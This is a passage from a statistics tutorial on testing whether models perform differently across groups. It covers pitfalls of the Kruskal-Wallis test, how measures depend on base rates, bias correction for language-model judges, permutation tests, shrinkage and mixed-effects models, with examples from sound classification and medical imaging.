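| Groups of 10, 20, 20 and 50, pseudo-ranks | 0.78 |

An ordinary analysis of variance found no interaction with either set of sizes.

Ranks distort the gap between the models because half of the 100 scores in the unequal design belong to the group with a mean of 8. A score that rises from 8 to 9 passes most of that group's scores, but one that rises from 9 to 10 passes far fewer. The true relative effects of the two models are 0.93 and 0.68 on the first device and 0.68 and 0.27 on the second, so the gap looks much larger on the second device.

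This can also happen when both models answer the same items and only the strata differ in size, as in most disaggregated evaluations. Brunner and colleagues work through an example with the same four means, where each model has 2,000 scores in one stratum and 50 in the other. The gap between the models' relative effects is 0.46 in the large stratum and 0.26 in the small one. With that much data, a rank test would almost certainly indicate an interaction.

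Pseudo-ranks remove the effect of the group sizes, but a test on them can still find an interaction that the means do not have. With two models and two strata, the effects in this example balance because the four distributions are symmetric. With three strata they need not balance. Suppose one model averages 0, 1 and 5 in three strata, the other averages one point more in each, and the scores vary very little around these averages. The gap between the models' unweighted relative effects is 0.25 in the first two strata but 0.17 in the third, because fewer groups score near 5 and 6. With enough data, a test on pseudo-ranks would detect this difference as an interaction.

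Right/wrong scores don't have this problem, because differences in relative effects are proportional to differences in accuracy. For graded scores, such as ratings or pass rates, it is safer to subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and compare these differences across strata, provided that a difference of a given size means the same thing anywhere on the scale.

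## Does a difference between groups show that the model treats one of them worse?

The Kruskal-Wallis test compares scores but cannot show why they differ. Suppose a network scores lower in Paris than in Vienna, the clips are independent and the p-value is tiny. The network may really be worse on Paris clips. But the Paris clips may also include more of the difficult scene classes, harder examples of the same classes, or poorer recordings. The performance measure may depend on how common each class is. If a person or another model graded the answers, the grader may have been stricter with one group. More data of the same kind wouldn't rule out any of these explanations.

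### Different scenes in different places

In the sound study, each location belongs to only one scene class. *TUT urban acoustic scenes 2018 development* (Heittola, Mesaros and Virtanen, 2018) lists 83 test locations, including 12 metro stations but only six public squares and six shopping malls. So a low score at one square could be due to that square or to squares in general.

Differences between the classes alone would make accuracy vary widely between locations. Suppose every location had exactly the accuracy that the baseline network of Mesaros and colleagues reached on its class, so that no location was harder than any other of its class. The network's accuracy was twice as high for streets with traffic as for public squares, so the location accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. A Kruskal-Wallis test on the 2,518 clips, with locations as the groups,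 would give an H of about 169 and a p-value below 0.0000001.

It is fairer to compare each square with the other squares. For each class, however, DCASE, the challenge that released the data, put about 70% of each city's locations into the training set and the rest into the test set. The six test squares therefore probably come from six different cities, so an analyst can't tell whether the city or the square itself is difficult.

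The mix of classes matters less when comparing whole cities, because every city has all ten. Replacing 30 clips from a square with 30 from a busy street would still raise a city's accuracy by about 3 points. DCASE ranked systems by the average of their ten class accuracies, which gives every class equal weight. Using that average within each city would remove the effect of the mix.

### Harder clips or a weaker network?

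Two cities with the same mix of classes can still differ in difficulty. All five architectures trained on device A clips perform worst or second-worst on Paris, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to one architecture.

The Paris clips may be ambiguous. Some scenes are hard to tell apart in any city. On the challenge's evaluation data, for example, the baseline network recognised 34% of the clips from public squares and labelled another 33% as pedestrian streets. Alternatively, all five networks may have learned too little about Paris, since they shared the same training data.

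We would need further experiments, not just the scores, to distinguish between these explanations. If human listeners also did worst on the Paris clips, those clips would probably be harder than those from other cities. If adding Paris recordings to the training data closed the gap, it would mean the networks had needed more examples from that city.

### What differs between the devices?

Mesaros and colleagues recorded 24 hours of development data with device A but released only two hours from each phone. DCASE confirms that device A also recorded those two hours, but most of device A's clips have no phone version. The dataset paper doesn't state how many of the 83 test locations the phone clips come from.

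Comparing all 2,518 test clips from device A with the 180 from a phone could confuse differences between devices with differences between places. An analyst can avoid this by keeping only the device A clips recorded at the same moments as the phone clips, and can then compare the matched results with McNemar's test or Cochran's Q test.

Even with matched clips, the gap between devices could have causes other than microphone quality. The person recording wore device A's microphones in the ears, held the Samsung at torso height and carried the iPhone in a sleeve on a backpack strap. The networks were also trained on more than ten times as many clips from device A as from either phone. Training a network on 540 clips from each device would show how much of the gap comes from that imbalance.

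The gap also varies by scene. The table gives some of the baseline network's accuracies, in per cent, after training only on clips from device A.

| | Device A | Device B | Device C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 56.7 | 70.6 | 86.1 |
| Pedestrian street | 55.5 | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all ten classes | 58.9 | 45.1 | 46.2 |

The network recognised more of the bus clips when they came from a phone, though these figures are rough because each phone supplied only about 18 clips per class. A likely reason is that the network labelled phone recordings "bus" more often in general. That would raise its accuracy on buses without making it better at telling buses from other scenes.

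### Which measures can be compared across groups?

Some measures change with the base rate, the share of items that belong to the class of interest. Suppose a model detects a disease with a sensitivity of 80% (the share of sick patients it flags) and a specificity of 90% (the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag) in each of two groups. Half of the first group is sick, but only a tenth of the second is.

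| | 50% sick | 10% sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% |
| Precision | 89% | 47% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

The model's accuracy is slightly higher in the second group, but its F1 is much lower. F1 depends on precision, the share of flagged patients who are really sick, and precision falls because the second group has more healthy people to flag by mistake. In their paper on *meval*, a toolbox for checking medical imaging models, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against comparing F1 or precision-recall curves between groups with different base rates.

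This problem may affect the location scores in the sound study, which Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured by F1. If they calculated F1 from each location's own clips, the base rate was 100%. Precision would then be 100% wherever the network got any clip right, because a clip from a square can't be wrongly labelled "square". If the network recognised a share r of the clips (its recall), F1 would be 2r/(1 + r).

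A location with a recall of 68% would then have an F1 of 0.81. Across the whole test set, where false positives occur, a precision and recall of 68% give an F1 of only 0.68. Dividing the location's F1 by the overall F1, as the researchers did, would make this typical location look 19% better than average. They noticed that most locations had ratios above 1 and attributed this to the worst locations having more clips. The difference in base rates could be another reason, and it would also make the worst locations look better than they are. For example, a ratio of 0.55 would mean the network recognised only 23% of the clips there, about a third of its overall rate.

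The expected calibration error, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, has a different problem because it depends on the number of items. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences. Chance differences tend to be larger with fewer items, and they don't cancel out because they all count as positive. If a perfectly calibrated network's clips fell evenly into ten bins and its accuracy was about 70% in each, the error would average about 0.02 with device A's 2,518 clips but 0.09 with a phone's 180. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox includes a corrected version.

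AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the pairwise effect of positive items over negative ones in the model's scores. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it can still differ between groups if one group's cases are harder to recognise.

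### Two medical examples

Sutariya and Petersen trained one network to recognise malignant skin lesions and compared its performance across groups of patients and parts of the body. Accuracy differed significantly between groups, but AUROC did not. They concluded that accuracy differed mainly because malignant lesions are more common in some groups than in others.

Their second network read chest X-rays, and they studied its "no finding" label, which marks an X-ray without signs of disease. Specificity for this label is the share of patients with a finding whom the network correctly doesn't label as healthy. It differed significantly between racial groups, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found earlier, but AUROC again did not.

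The two results are compatible because specificity depends on the threshold above which the network gives the label. Suppose the network's "no finding" scores average 1 for healthy patients and −1 for sick ones in one group, and each average is 0.5 higher in another group. If all the scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, AUROC is 0.92 in both groups. But with a threshold of 0, the network wrongly labels 16% of sick patients as healthy in the first group and 31% in the second.

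Sutariya and Petersen found a similar pattern when they compared Black and white patients. The network separated healthy from sick patients about equally well in both groups, but the same threshold produced a different balance of errors in each. An equal AUROC therefore doesn't rule out unequal treatment. This pattern suggests that adjusting the threshold or the scores might help more than training the network to recognise disease better.

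The evidence for equal AUROC is weak, though. The test set had about 350 X-rays per racial group, about 35 of them labeled "no finding". With samples this small, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 between two groups.

### When the best possible model performs unequally

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness. They point out that groups often differ in health or income because of social disparities. When they do, even the best possible model, trained on unlimited representative data, will usually perform better in some groups than in others.

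Causal diagrams can help show when this happens. In a medical reading of one diagram, the three variables are a patient's group, whether the patient has a disease, and the patient's symptoms. An arrow runs from disease to symptoms because the disease causes them. A two-headed arrow between group and disease represents an unobserved cause, such as living conditions, that makes the disease more common in one group. No arrow joins group and symptoms directly, so the disease tends to produce the same symptoms in every group. Researchers call this label shift.

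Pfohl and colleagues simulated label shift in two groups of equal size, with base rates of 50% and 10%. We can treat their single input variable as a symptom score, which averages 1 for sick people and −1 for healthy people, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how the best possible models would perform if they flagged everyone whose probability of disease was above 50%.

| | 50% sick | 10% sick |
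|---|---|---|
| **Model that sees only the symptom score** | | |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 72% |
| Specificity | 92% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 90% |
| **Model that also sees the group** | | |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 46% |
| Specificity | 84% | 98% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 93% |

With enough patients, a Kruskal-Wallis test on the right/wrong scores would find a significant difference between the groups for either model. For the first model, the difference arises only because healthy people are easier to classify and the second group has more of them. The second model is more accurate than the first in both groups, and no model using the same information could do better. Yet its sensitivity differs by 38 points between the groups, because the same symptoms are weaker evidence of disease in a group where the disease is rare.

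The gap in sensitivity is therefore not a sign of poor training, but it still matters to sick people in the second group because the model misses more than half of them. A lower threshold would find more of them but also flag more healthy people, and which threshold is better depends on what happens to the patients afterwards. Pfohl and colleagues limit their argument to cases where predicting accurately for every group serves the fairness goal, and they note that even accurate models can make disparities worse.

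### Controlling for the explanation

Pfohl and colleagues recommend keeping the ordinary comparison of groups and adding one that controls for a variable that might explain the gap, such as disease status. The analyst reweights the whole population so that this variable has the same distribution as in the group of interest. If the model then performs equally well on the reweighted population and the group, the variable explains the gap.

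The first model in the table has an overall accuracy of 86% in the first group and 90% in the second. Reweighting the first group so that 10% are sick raises its accuracy to 90%, so the difference in base rates explains the whole gap. In the sound study, controlling for scene class in this way would mean comparing each square with all the squares.

The right variable to control for depends on the causal diagram. Controlling for disease status does not fully explain the second model's gap, because that model gives different results for patients with the same symptoms in the two groups. The analyst can instead control for the model's risk score to test whether people with the same score are equally likely to be sick in both groups.

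When the method was applied to census data from California, the input variables explained racial differences in performance better for predicting income than for predicting enrolment in public health insurance. In the insurance task, knowing a person's race also improved predictions for nearly every racial group, so the other inputs lacked relevant information.

Controlling for differences between groups can also hide a model's failures. Suppose a disease depends on age in the same way in two groups, but one group is older. If a model that doesn't use group membership predicts badly for all older people, controlling for age will remove the gap between the groups. The bad predictions will still mainly affect the older group, and better training might have prevented them. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that if people were selected into the data in a biased way, both kinds of comparison may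 be invalid without assumptions about that bias.

### When a language model gives the scores

When a language model grades the items, a difference between groups may come from the grading. If the model overrates every group equally, its bias cancels out in the comparison. But the bias can also differ between groups. For example, language models tend to give longer answers higher scores, so a group with longer answers could score higher even if its answers are no better.

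Arawjo simulated judges with different amounts of bias and random error scoring groups that had no real difference. Kruskal-Wallis tests on their scores gave false positives 15.6% of the time on average, against a nominal 5%. In a second experiment, with real language-model judges, the false-positive rate was 88.7%, but this test was deliberately harsh because each group's scores came from a different judge.

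Researchers usually defend judge scores by showing that they agree with human scores on a small sample. In Arawjo's simulations of two-group tests, such agreement gave poor protection against false positives. For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of a false positive peaked when several common measures of agreement (where 1 is perfect) were between about 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to 5% only above 0.99. For right/wrong scores, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 still left a false positive rate of about 37%.

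Close agreement with human scores can make a biased judge more likely to produce a false difference between groups, because less random error hides the bias. Suppose a judge favours one group by 0.3 standard deviations, and each group has 100 essays. If the judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.45 with the human scores within each group, a t-test will find a false difference about 16% of the time. If the correlation is 0.89, it will find one about 47% of the time.

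### Correcting the Kruskal-Wallis test for a biased judge

Arawjo's correction requires human scores for a random sample of items from each group. It uses prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining many machine predictions with a few human labels. Since H depends on the pairwise effects between groups, the test corrects those effects instead of the ranks. For each pair of groups, it calculates

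corrected effect = human effect + λ × (judge effect on the other items − judge effect on the labelled items)

The human effect comes from the human scores on the labelled items. The judge's bias affects both terms in the brackets, so it cancels out on average, leaving information about how the labelled items happen to differ from the rest. The weight λ ranges from 0 to 1 and is close to 0 if the judge's scores predict the human ones poorly.

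Suppose people's scores give an effect of 0.53 on the labelled essays, while the judge's scores give 0.62 on those essays and 0.60 on the others. With a λ of 0.8, the corrected effect is 0.53 + 0.8 × (0.60 − 0.62) = 0.514. The test combines the corrected effects for all pairs into one statistic, which measures how far they are from 0.5 relative to their estimated chance variation, including the uncertainty from having only a few human labels. The p-value comes from an F distribution.

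The corrected test gave false positives 5.2% of the time in the simulations and 5.6% with the real judges. Its power to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations was 89%, compared with 42% for a test on the human-labelled items only.

The labels must be a random sample. When Arawjo simulated non-random labelling, the false positive rate still averaged 5.4% but reached 28.5% in the worst case. The simulations of the corrected Kruskal-Wallis test covered ratings and continuous scores, but not right/wrong scores. Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 labels per group and using none of them to tune the judge. The correction assumes the human scores are correct, so it cannot remove a bias that the human raters share.

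Arawjo tried the test on 860 essays by students learning English in the United States, on four topics. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The average score from six language models agreed fairly well with the raters' scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.66 on a sample of 30 essays per topic. But the models scored essays on being busy too high and those on distance learning slightly too low. An ordinary Kruskal-Wallis test on the models' scores gave a p-value of 0.00019. Correction with the human scores for the 120 sampled essays raised the p-value to 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of essays, the result was significant in only 15.

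## When is another method better, and what should be reported?

Many of the problems described so far affect other tests too. A t-test or an analysis of variance (ANOVA) is also unreliable if an analyst treats clips from one location as independent, if the cities contain different scenes, or if a biased judge supplies the scores. Replacing the Kruskal-Wallis test helps only if the new method deals with the problem directly.

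The test also has advantages. *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* notes that it assumes only random, independent data that can be put in order. One extreme score cannot dominate the result, and transforming the scores doesn't change it as long as their order stays the same. For example, perplexity, a common measure of how well a language model predicts text, is the exponential of log-loss, so the two give the same H but can give different results in an ANOVA.

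These advantages come with little loss of power. With large samples of normally distributed scores, the test needs only about 5% more data than ANOVA to detect a small shift. It also compares any number of groups with one p-value and one 5% risk of a false positive, and running it takes one line of code. For independent right/wrong scores, where it amounts to Pearson's chi-squared test, there is little reason to use another omnibus test.

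### Hothorn's case against the test

Hothorn (2023) argues in *The Kruskal Wallis test can not be recommended* that researchers should stop using the Kruskal-Wallis test. It can miss differences in spread or shape, gives no confidence intervals, and cannot test for a difference in a chosen direction. It is also hard to extend the test to several factors or to control for other variables. Hothorn also considers it a confusing first step before post-hoc tests, because the two stages test for different kinds of difference.

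The proposed replacement compares each group with the overall average in three ways. Ordinary ranks detect a tendency towards higher or lower scores. Ansari-Bradley scores count inwards from both ends of the ranking, so they detect differences in spread. Savage scores stretch out one end of the ranking, which makes them sensitive to some differences in shape. For k groups, this gives 3k comparisons, and the test uses the largest statistic among them. The cut-off allows for correlations between the comparisons, and each comparison gets its own adjusted p-value.

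Hothorn simulated four groups of 20 scores. The table gives the percentage of significant results at a nominal 5% level.

| | Kruskal-Wallis, normal scores | Joint test, normal scores | Kruskal-Wallis, skewed scores | Joint test, skewed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 4.6 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Different averages | 82.5 | 85.1 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| Different spreads | 10.9 | 76.5 | 16.3 | 79.9 |
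| Both | 24.5 | 85.3 | 64.7 | 97.5 |

The joint test is far better than the Kruskal-Wallis test at detecting differences in spread. When only the averages differ, its small lead could come from its higher false positive rate. The choice therefore depends on whether the evaluator cares about spread, as someone who needs a model to be equally reliable everywhere might. For right/wrong scores, the joint test has no such advantage, because all three kinds of score reduce to accuracy.

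The confidence intervals are also of limited use, because an interval in ranks is hard to interpret and would change with the sample sizes. In an example with 40 mice, Hothorn reports that the highest dose of a treatment increased reaction time by at least 10.6 minutes. This limit must be 10.6 ranks, because the reaction times are all below about 10 minutes and the published code fits this comparison to ranks.

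Hothorn's objection about other variables is more serious for model evaluation, because the Kruskal-Wallis test cannot control for variables such as scene class when comparing cities. Hothorn also advises, more broadly, skipping the omnibus test and testing the comparisons of interest directly, such as each treatment against a control. This suits an evaluator who already knows which groups matter.

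### A permutation test for any measure

The Kruskal-Wallis test needs a score for every item, but measures such as AUROC and precision are defined only for a whole set of items. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test that compares two groups on any such measure.

An ordinary permutation test, which shuffles the group labels, is exact if the groups are alike in every way. But a fairness check usually tests only whether one measure is equal across groups, and they may differ in other ways that affect how much the measure varies by chance.

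DiCiccio and colleagues illustrate the problem with two groups of 200 items. About 160 items are positive in the first group and 40 in the second. The classifier misses 10% of the positives in both, so it is fair by this measure. The difference between the two miss rates has a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/160 + 1/40)) = 5.3 percentage points

After shuffling, each group has about 100 positives, and the standard error falls to 4.2 points. The test therefore underestimates chance variation. The two standard errors imply a false positive rate of about 12% at a nominal 5% level, and the rate in 10,000 simulations was 12.2%.

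The solution is to studentise the difference, which means dividing it by its estimated standard error:

1. Calculate the difference between the groups and divide it by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the group labels many times, recalculating both the difference and its standard error after each shuffle.
3. Find the proportion of shuffles in which the ratio is at least as far from zero as the original one.

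If there is no formula for the standard error, the analyst can estimate it by bootstrapping. The studentised test gave false positives 4.9% of the time in the same simulation, compared with 10.8% for a bootstrap test without studentising.

The difference was much larger in another simulation, where a personal attribute had no correlation with the model's error but strongly affected the spread of that error. The software package FairTest, which shuffles without studentising, found a significant correlation 75% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the studentised test.

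The guarantee holds only for large samples, and the items must still be independent. For a miss rate alone, it is simpler to keep only the positive items and compare the groups' accuracies on them. The permutation test is most useful for measures without such a shortcut.

### Comparing each group with the rest

An analyst can also use a two-group test to compare each group with all items outside it. This takes six tests for six cities, instead of 15 pairwise tests. CNN6's accuracy is 62.0% in Paris, 7.9 points below its average in the other five cities. With 420 independent clips per city, the p-value is 0.0014. Paris is the only city that differs significantly from the rest after a Bonferroni correction for six tests.

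But one bad group affects every comparison. If a model scored 50% in Paris and 70% in the other five cities, Vienna would be four points above the other cities combined, because they include Paris. With enough clips, each of the five equally good cities would score significantly higher than the rest. An analyst should look at the scores before concluding that a group is unusual.

The toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen combines complement comparisons with the studentised permutation test and Holm's correction. When a group combines several attributes, its definition of the complement is unusual. For example, it compares women under 25 only with men aged 25 or over, leaving out older women and younger men. Suppose women score 5 points lower than men, young people score 5 points lower than older people, and the four groups are equally large. Young women then score 10 points below older men but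 6.7 points below everyone else on average. The toolbox's definition gives a larger gap here but uses only a third of the available comparison data.

### Hidden groups in chest X-rays

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used the more common definition, which is all remaining cases. They trained a network to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. They wanted to find out whether recorded attributes, such as sex, age and the direction of the X-ray, can be used to identify the groups in which the network fails.

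The researchers defined 17 groups from recorded attributes and used a clustering algorithm to find 15 more. The algorithm grouped images by the network's predictions and by visual features from CLIP, a general model of images and text. The researchers fitted the clusters on separate validation images, then assigned each test image to one. They used z-tests to compare each group's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity with those of the images outside the group, and a similar test to compare AUROC. They applied Bonferroni corrections to all the tests.

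| | Recorded groups | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an enlarged heart | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Groups with significantly different accuracy | 8 of 17 | 11 of 15 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| Groups with significantly different sensitivity | 6 of 17 | 7 of 15 |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

A single Kruskal-Wallis test could have compared the discovered groups but not the recorded ones, because the recorded groups overlap. For example, the same patient can be male, over 60 and overweight.

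Bissoto and colleagues conclude that gaps are larger between discovered groups than between recorded ones. Part of this difference arises because the algorithm uses the network's predictions to form the groups. The network labels nearly every image in the least accurate group as showing an enlarged heart. This almost guarantees high sensitivity (0.98) and low specificity (0.02), and the group's accuracy of 0.61 is close to the share of its patients who have the condition. The group also has a low AUROC, the only significant AUROC difference in the study. This may have a similar cause, because images with similar scores are hard to rank.

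Other groups are more informative. In one group made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the network found only 10% of the enlarged hearts. It also performed poorly on another group, which contained many patients with pacemakers. After the researchers retrained the network to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so this gain could be due to chance. The method seems most useful for finding groups to inspect more closely.

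### Pulling noisy estimates towards the average

When groups are very small, the main problem is often that their measured scores are unreliable. Shrinkage addresses this by pulling each score towards an overall average, with a stronger pull on noisier scores. Herlihy and colleagues give one version:

estimate = average + w × (observed score − average)

w = true variance/(true variance + sampling variance)

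As before, the true variance reflects real differences between groups and the sampling variance reflects noise. The table applies the formula to CNN6's accuracy in Paris, after training on clips from all three devices. It assumes the clips are independent and uses the average of the six cities on each device.

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Test clips per city | about 420 | about 30 |
| Observed accuracy in Paris | 63.1% | 38.1% |
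| Average of the six cities | 68.3% | 57.8% |
| True variance (squared points) | 16 | 34 |
| Sampling variance (squared points) | 5 | 78 |
| w | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Estimate for Paris | 64.3% | 51.8% |

The estimate for device A moves by about one point and the estimate for device B by almost 14. These shifts add some bias but remove more noise. For the six cities on device B, the observed accuracies have a typical error of 8.8 points. Using the overall average for every city would reduce this error to 5.8 points, and the weighted estimates reduce it to 4.9. These figures treat the average and the variances as known, although they can only be estimated roughly from six cities.

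Structured regression, which Herlihy and colleagues propose, can pull a group's estimate towards those of related groups. It predicts each group's score from attributes such as age and sex, with an extra term for every combination of attributes. A penalty on the size of these effects shrinks weak ones to zero. The method returns the observed scores if there is no penalty and gives every group the same estimate if the penalty is very large. Cross-validation is used to choose a penalty between these extremes.

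In samples of 5,000 diabetes patients in 32 groups, the method's estimates were much more accurate than the observed scores, especially for the small groups. Almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients. The method's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two simpler shrinkage methods were about as accurate but lacked a standard way to calculate intervals.

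Structured regression still requires choosing a unit of analysis. The researchers also studied five commercial speech recognisers with 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. They found a significant interaction between race and gender when they treated recordings as independent. After they averaged the recordings for each speaker, the separate effects of race and gender remained, but the interaction was no longer significant.

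Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) developed the approach further in *SureMap*. They treat a group's score as the sum of a shared effect, an effect of each attribute and an effect specific to the group's combination of attributes. If age seems to matter and sex does not, the estimate for older women relies mostly on data from other older people. They choose the amount of shrinkage with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the error from the same data, so no data need to be held back.

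SureMap can also use results from other organisations that have tested the same model. They need to share only their group averages, group sizes and an estimate of the variance, not individual records. With a tenth of a US census dataset, combining results from 50 states and territories roughly halved the error for a typical state compared with using its observed scores, although the error increased for two states. On 20 sets of speech recordings, combining results reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. With data from only one organisation, SureMap clearly beat structured regression on two datasets, but an older shrinkage method matched SureMap on a third.

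Shrinkage makes groups look more alike than their observed scores do. Khodak and colleagues warn that this can make conclusions about fairness too optimistic. If CNN6's true accuracy in Paris on device B really is 38%, an estimate of 52% hides a serious failure. An evaluator should therefore also publish the observed score and its confidence interval, which here is about 21% to 55%.

### Modelling clips within locations

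Mixed-effects logistic regression is a natural choice for right/wrong scores from clips nested in locations and cities. In the sound study, the model could be

log(p/(1 − p)) = constant + city effect + scene effect + location effect

where p is again the probability of a correct answer. The city and scene effects are fixed, meaning that the analyst estimates each one separately. The location effects are random draws from a normal distribution, and the analyst estimates only its variance.

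Suppose a typical location has an accuracy of 70%, which is 0.85 on the log-odds scale, and the location effects have a standard deviation of 0.7. A location one standard deviation below average would have an accuracy of 54%, and a location one standard deviation above average would have 82%. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 between clips from the same location.

To test whether the cities differ, the analyst compares the model's fit with and without the city effects. The test has five degrees of freedom, like H, but it controls for scene class and doesn't treat clips from one location as independent. The model also pulls the estimate for a location with few clips towards the average for its city and scene. The test's p-values are approximate because there are only about 14 test locations per city.

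If the question is about cities in general, the city effects should be random too. Six cities would give only a rough estimate of how much cities vary.

When several networks classify the same clips, the statistical model also needs a random effect for each clip. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* shows this with a simpler linear version, applied to six language models and 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. With a random effect only for subject, the standard error of the difference between two language models was 1.57 percentage points. Adding a random effect for each question reduced it to 1.30 points, because the analysis then accounted for all the language models having answered the same questions.

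The fitted model can also be wrong. In a simulation with weak clustering from the same paper, the software estimated the variance between clusters as zero, so the model treated the scores as independent. *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Mixed-Effects Logistic Regression* (2026) notes that tests of whether such models fit the data have been limited, and develops one that also works with small clusters. These models can also be slow to fit. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) uses a mixed-effects model to check predicted risks in each cluster, and names slow computation with many clusters as its main limitation.

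### Choosing a method

| Question | Suitable method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does one model's performance differ between independent groups? | Kruskal-Wallis test | It doesn't show which groups differ |
| The same, but the groups have different sizes and spreads | ANOVA-type test | It has less power when some groups are small |
| The same, but the items come in clusters | Mixed-effects logistic regression, or permuting whole clusters | It needs enough clusters in each group |
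| Do groups differ in AUROC or another overall measure? | Studentised permutation test of each group against the rest | One bad group affects every comparison |
| Is one of several models better on the same items? | Friedman test, or McNemar's test for two models with right/wrong scores | The items or other blocks must be independent |
| Do the models have different weak spots? | Logistic model with an interaction, or a comparison of score differences across groups | It needs much more data |
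| How well does a model perform in many tiny groups? | Structured regression or SureMap | Shrinkage can hide real gaps |

### What a report should contain

Many papers leave out the statistics altogether. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any. A p-value alone isn't enough either. A reader needs the following to judge a Kruskal-Wallis result:

- the unit of analysis, and whether the conclusion is about these items, new items or new training runs
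- the number of observations in each group, and the number of clusters if observations are related
- H, its degrees of freedom and the p-value, and whether the p-value comes from the chi-squared distribution or from permutations
- how the analyst handled ties and dependence
- each group's score with a confidence interval, and the size of the important gaps
- the number of tests, the correction for multiple testing, and which comparisons the researchers planned in advance

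The type of confidence interval matters in small groups. After running simulations, Arawjo warned against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. If a network gets all 30 clips from a city right, every bootstrap sample also has an accuracy of 100%, so the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, which Bissoto and colleagues used for accuracy, would run from 89% to 100%.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues gave all their Kruskal-Wallis results in one sentence. A fuller report for one network could read as follows, with brackets where the paper gives no figure or detail:

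> We tested whether the accuracy of CNN6, trained on device A clips, differs between six cities. The 2,518 test clips come from 83 locations, each with one scene class [clips and locations in each city]. Each observation was [a clip, a location or a training run]. Accuracy, averaged over five training runs, was 64.8% in Barcelona [95% interval], 70.2% in Helsinki [interval], 71.6% in London [interval], 62.0% in Paris [interval], 73.1% in Stockholm [interval] and 69.9% in Vienna [interval]. A Kruskal-Wallis test on [number] observations, corrected for ties, gave H = [value] with 5 degrees of freedom and p = [value], calculated from [the chi-squared distribution or permutations]. We estimated the correlation between clips from the same location at [value] and allowed for it by [method]. This was one of ten tests, covering two factors and five architectures, and we corrected the p-values with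 [method]. The pairs of cities that differed after correction were [pairs, with gaps in percentage points and intervals]. The conclusion applies to [the recorded clips, or other locations in these cities].

A report for devices would instead use Cochran's Q test on the matched clips and state how many there were.
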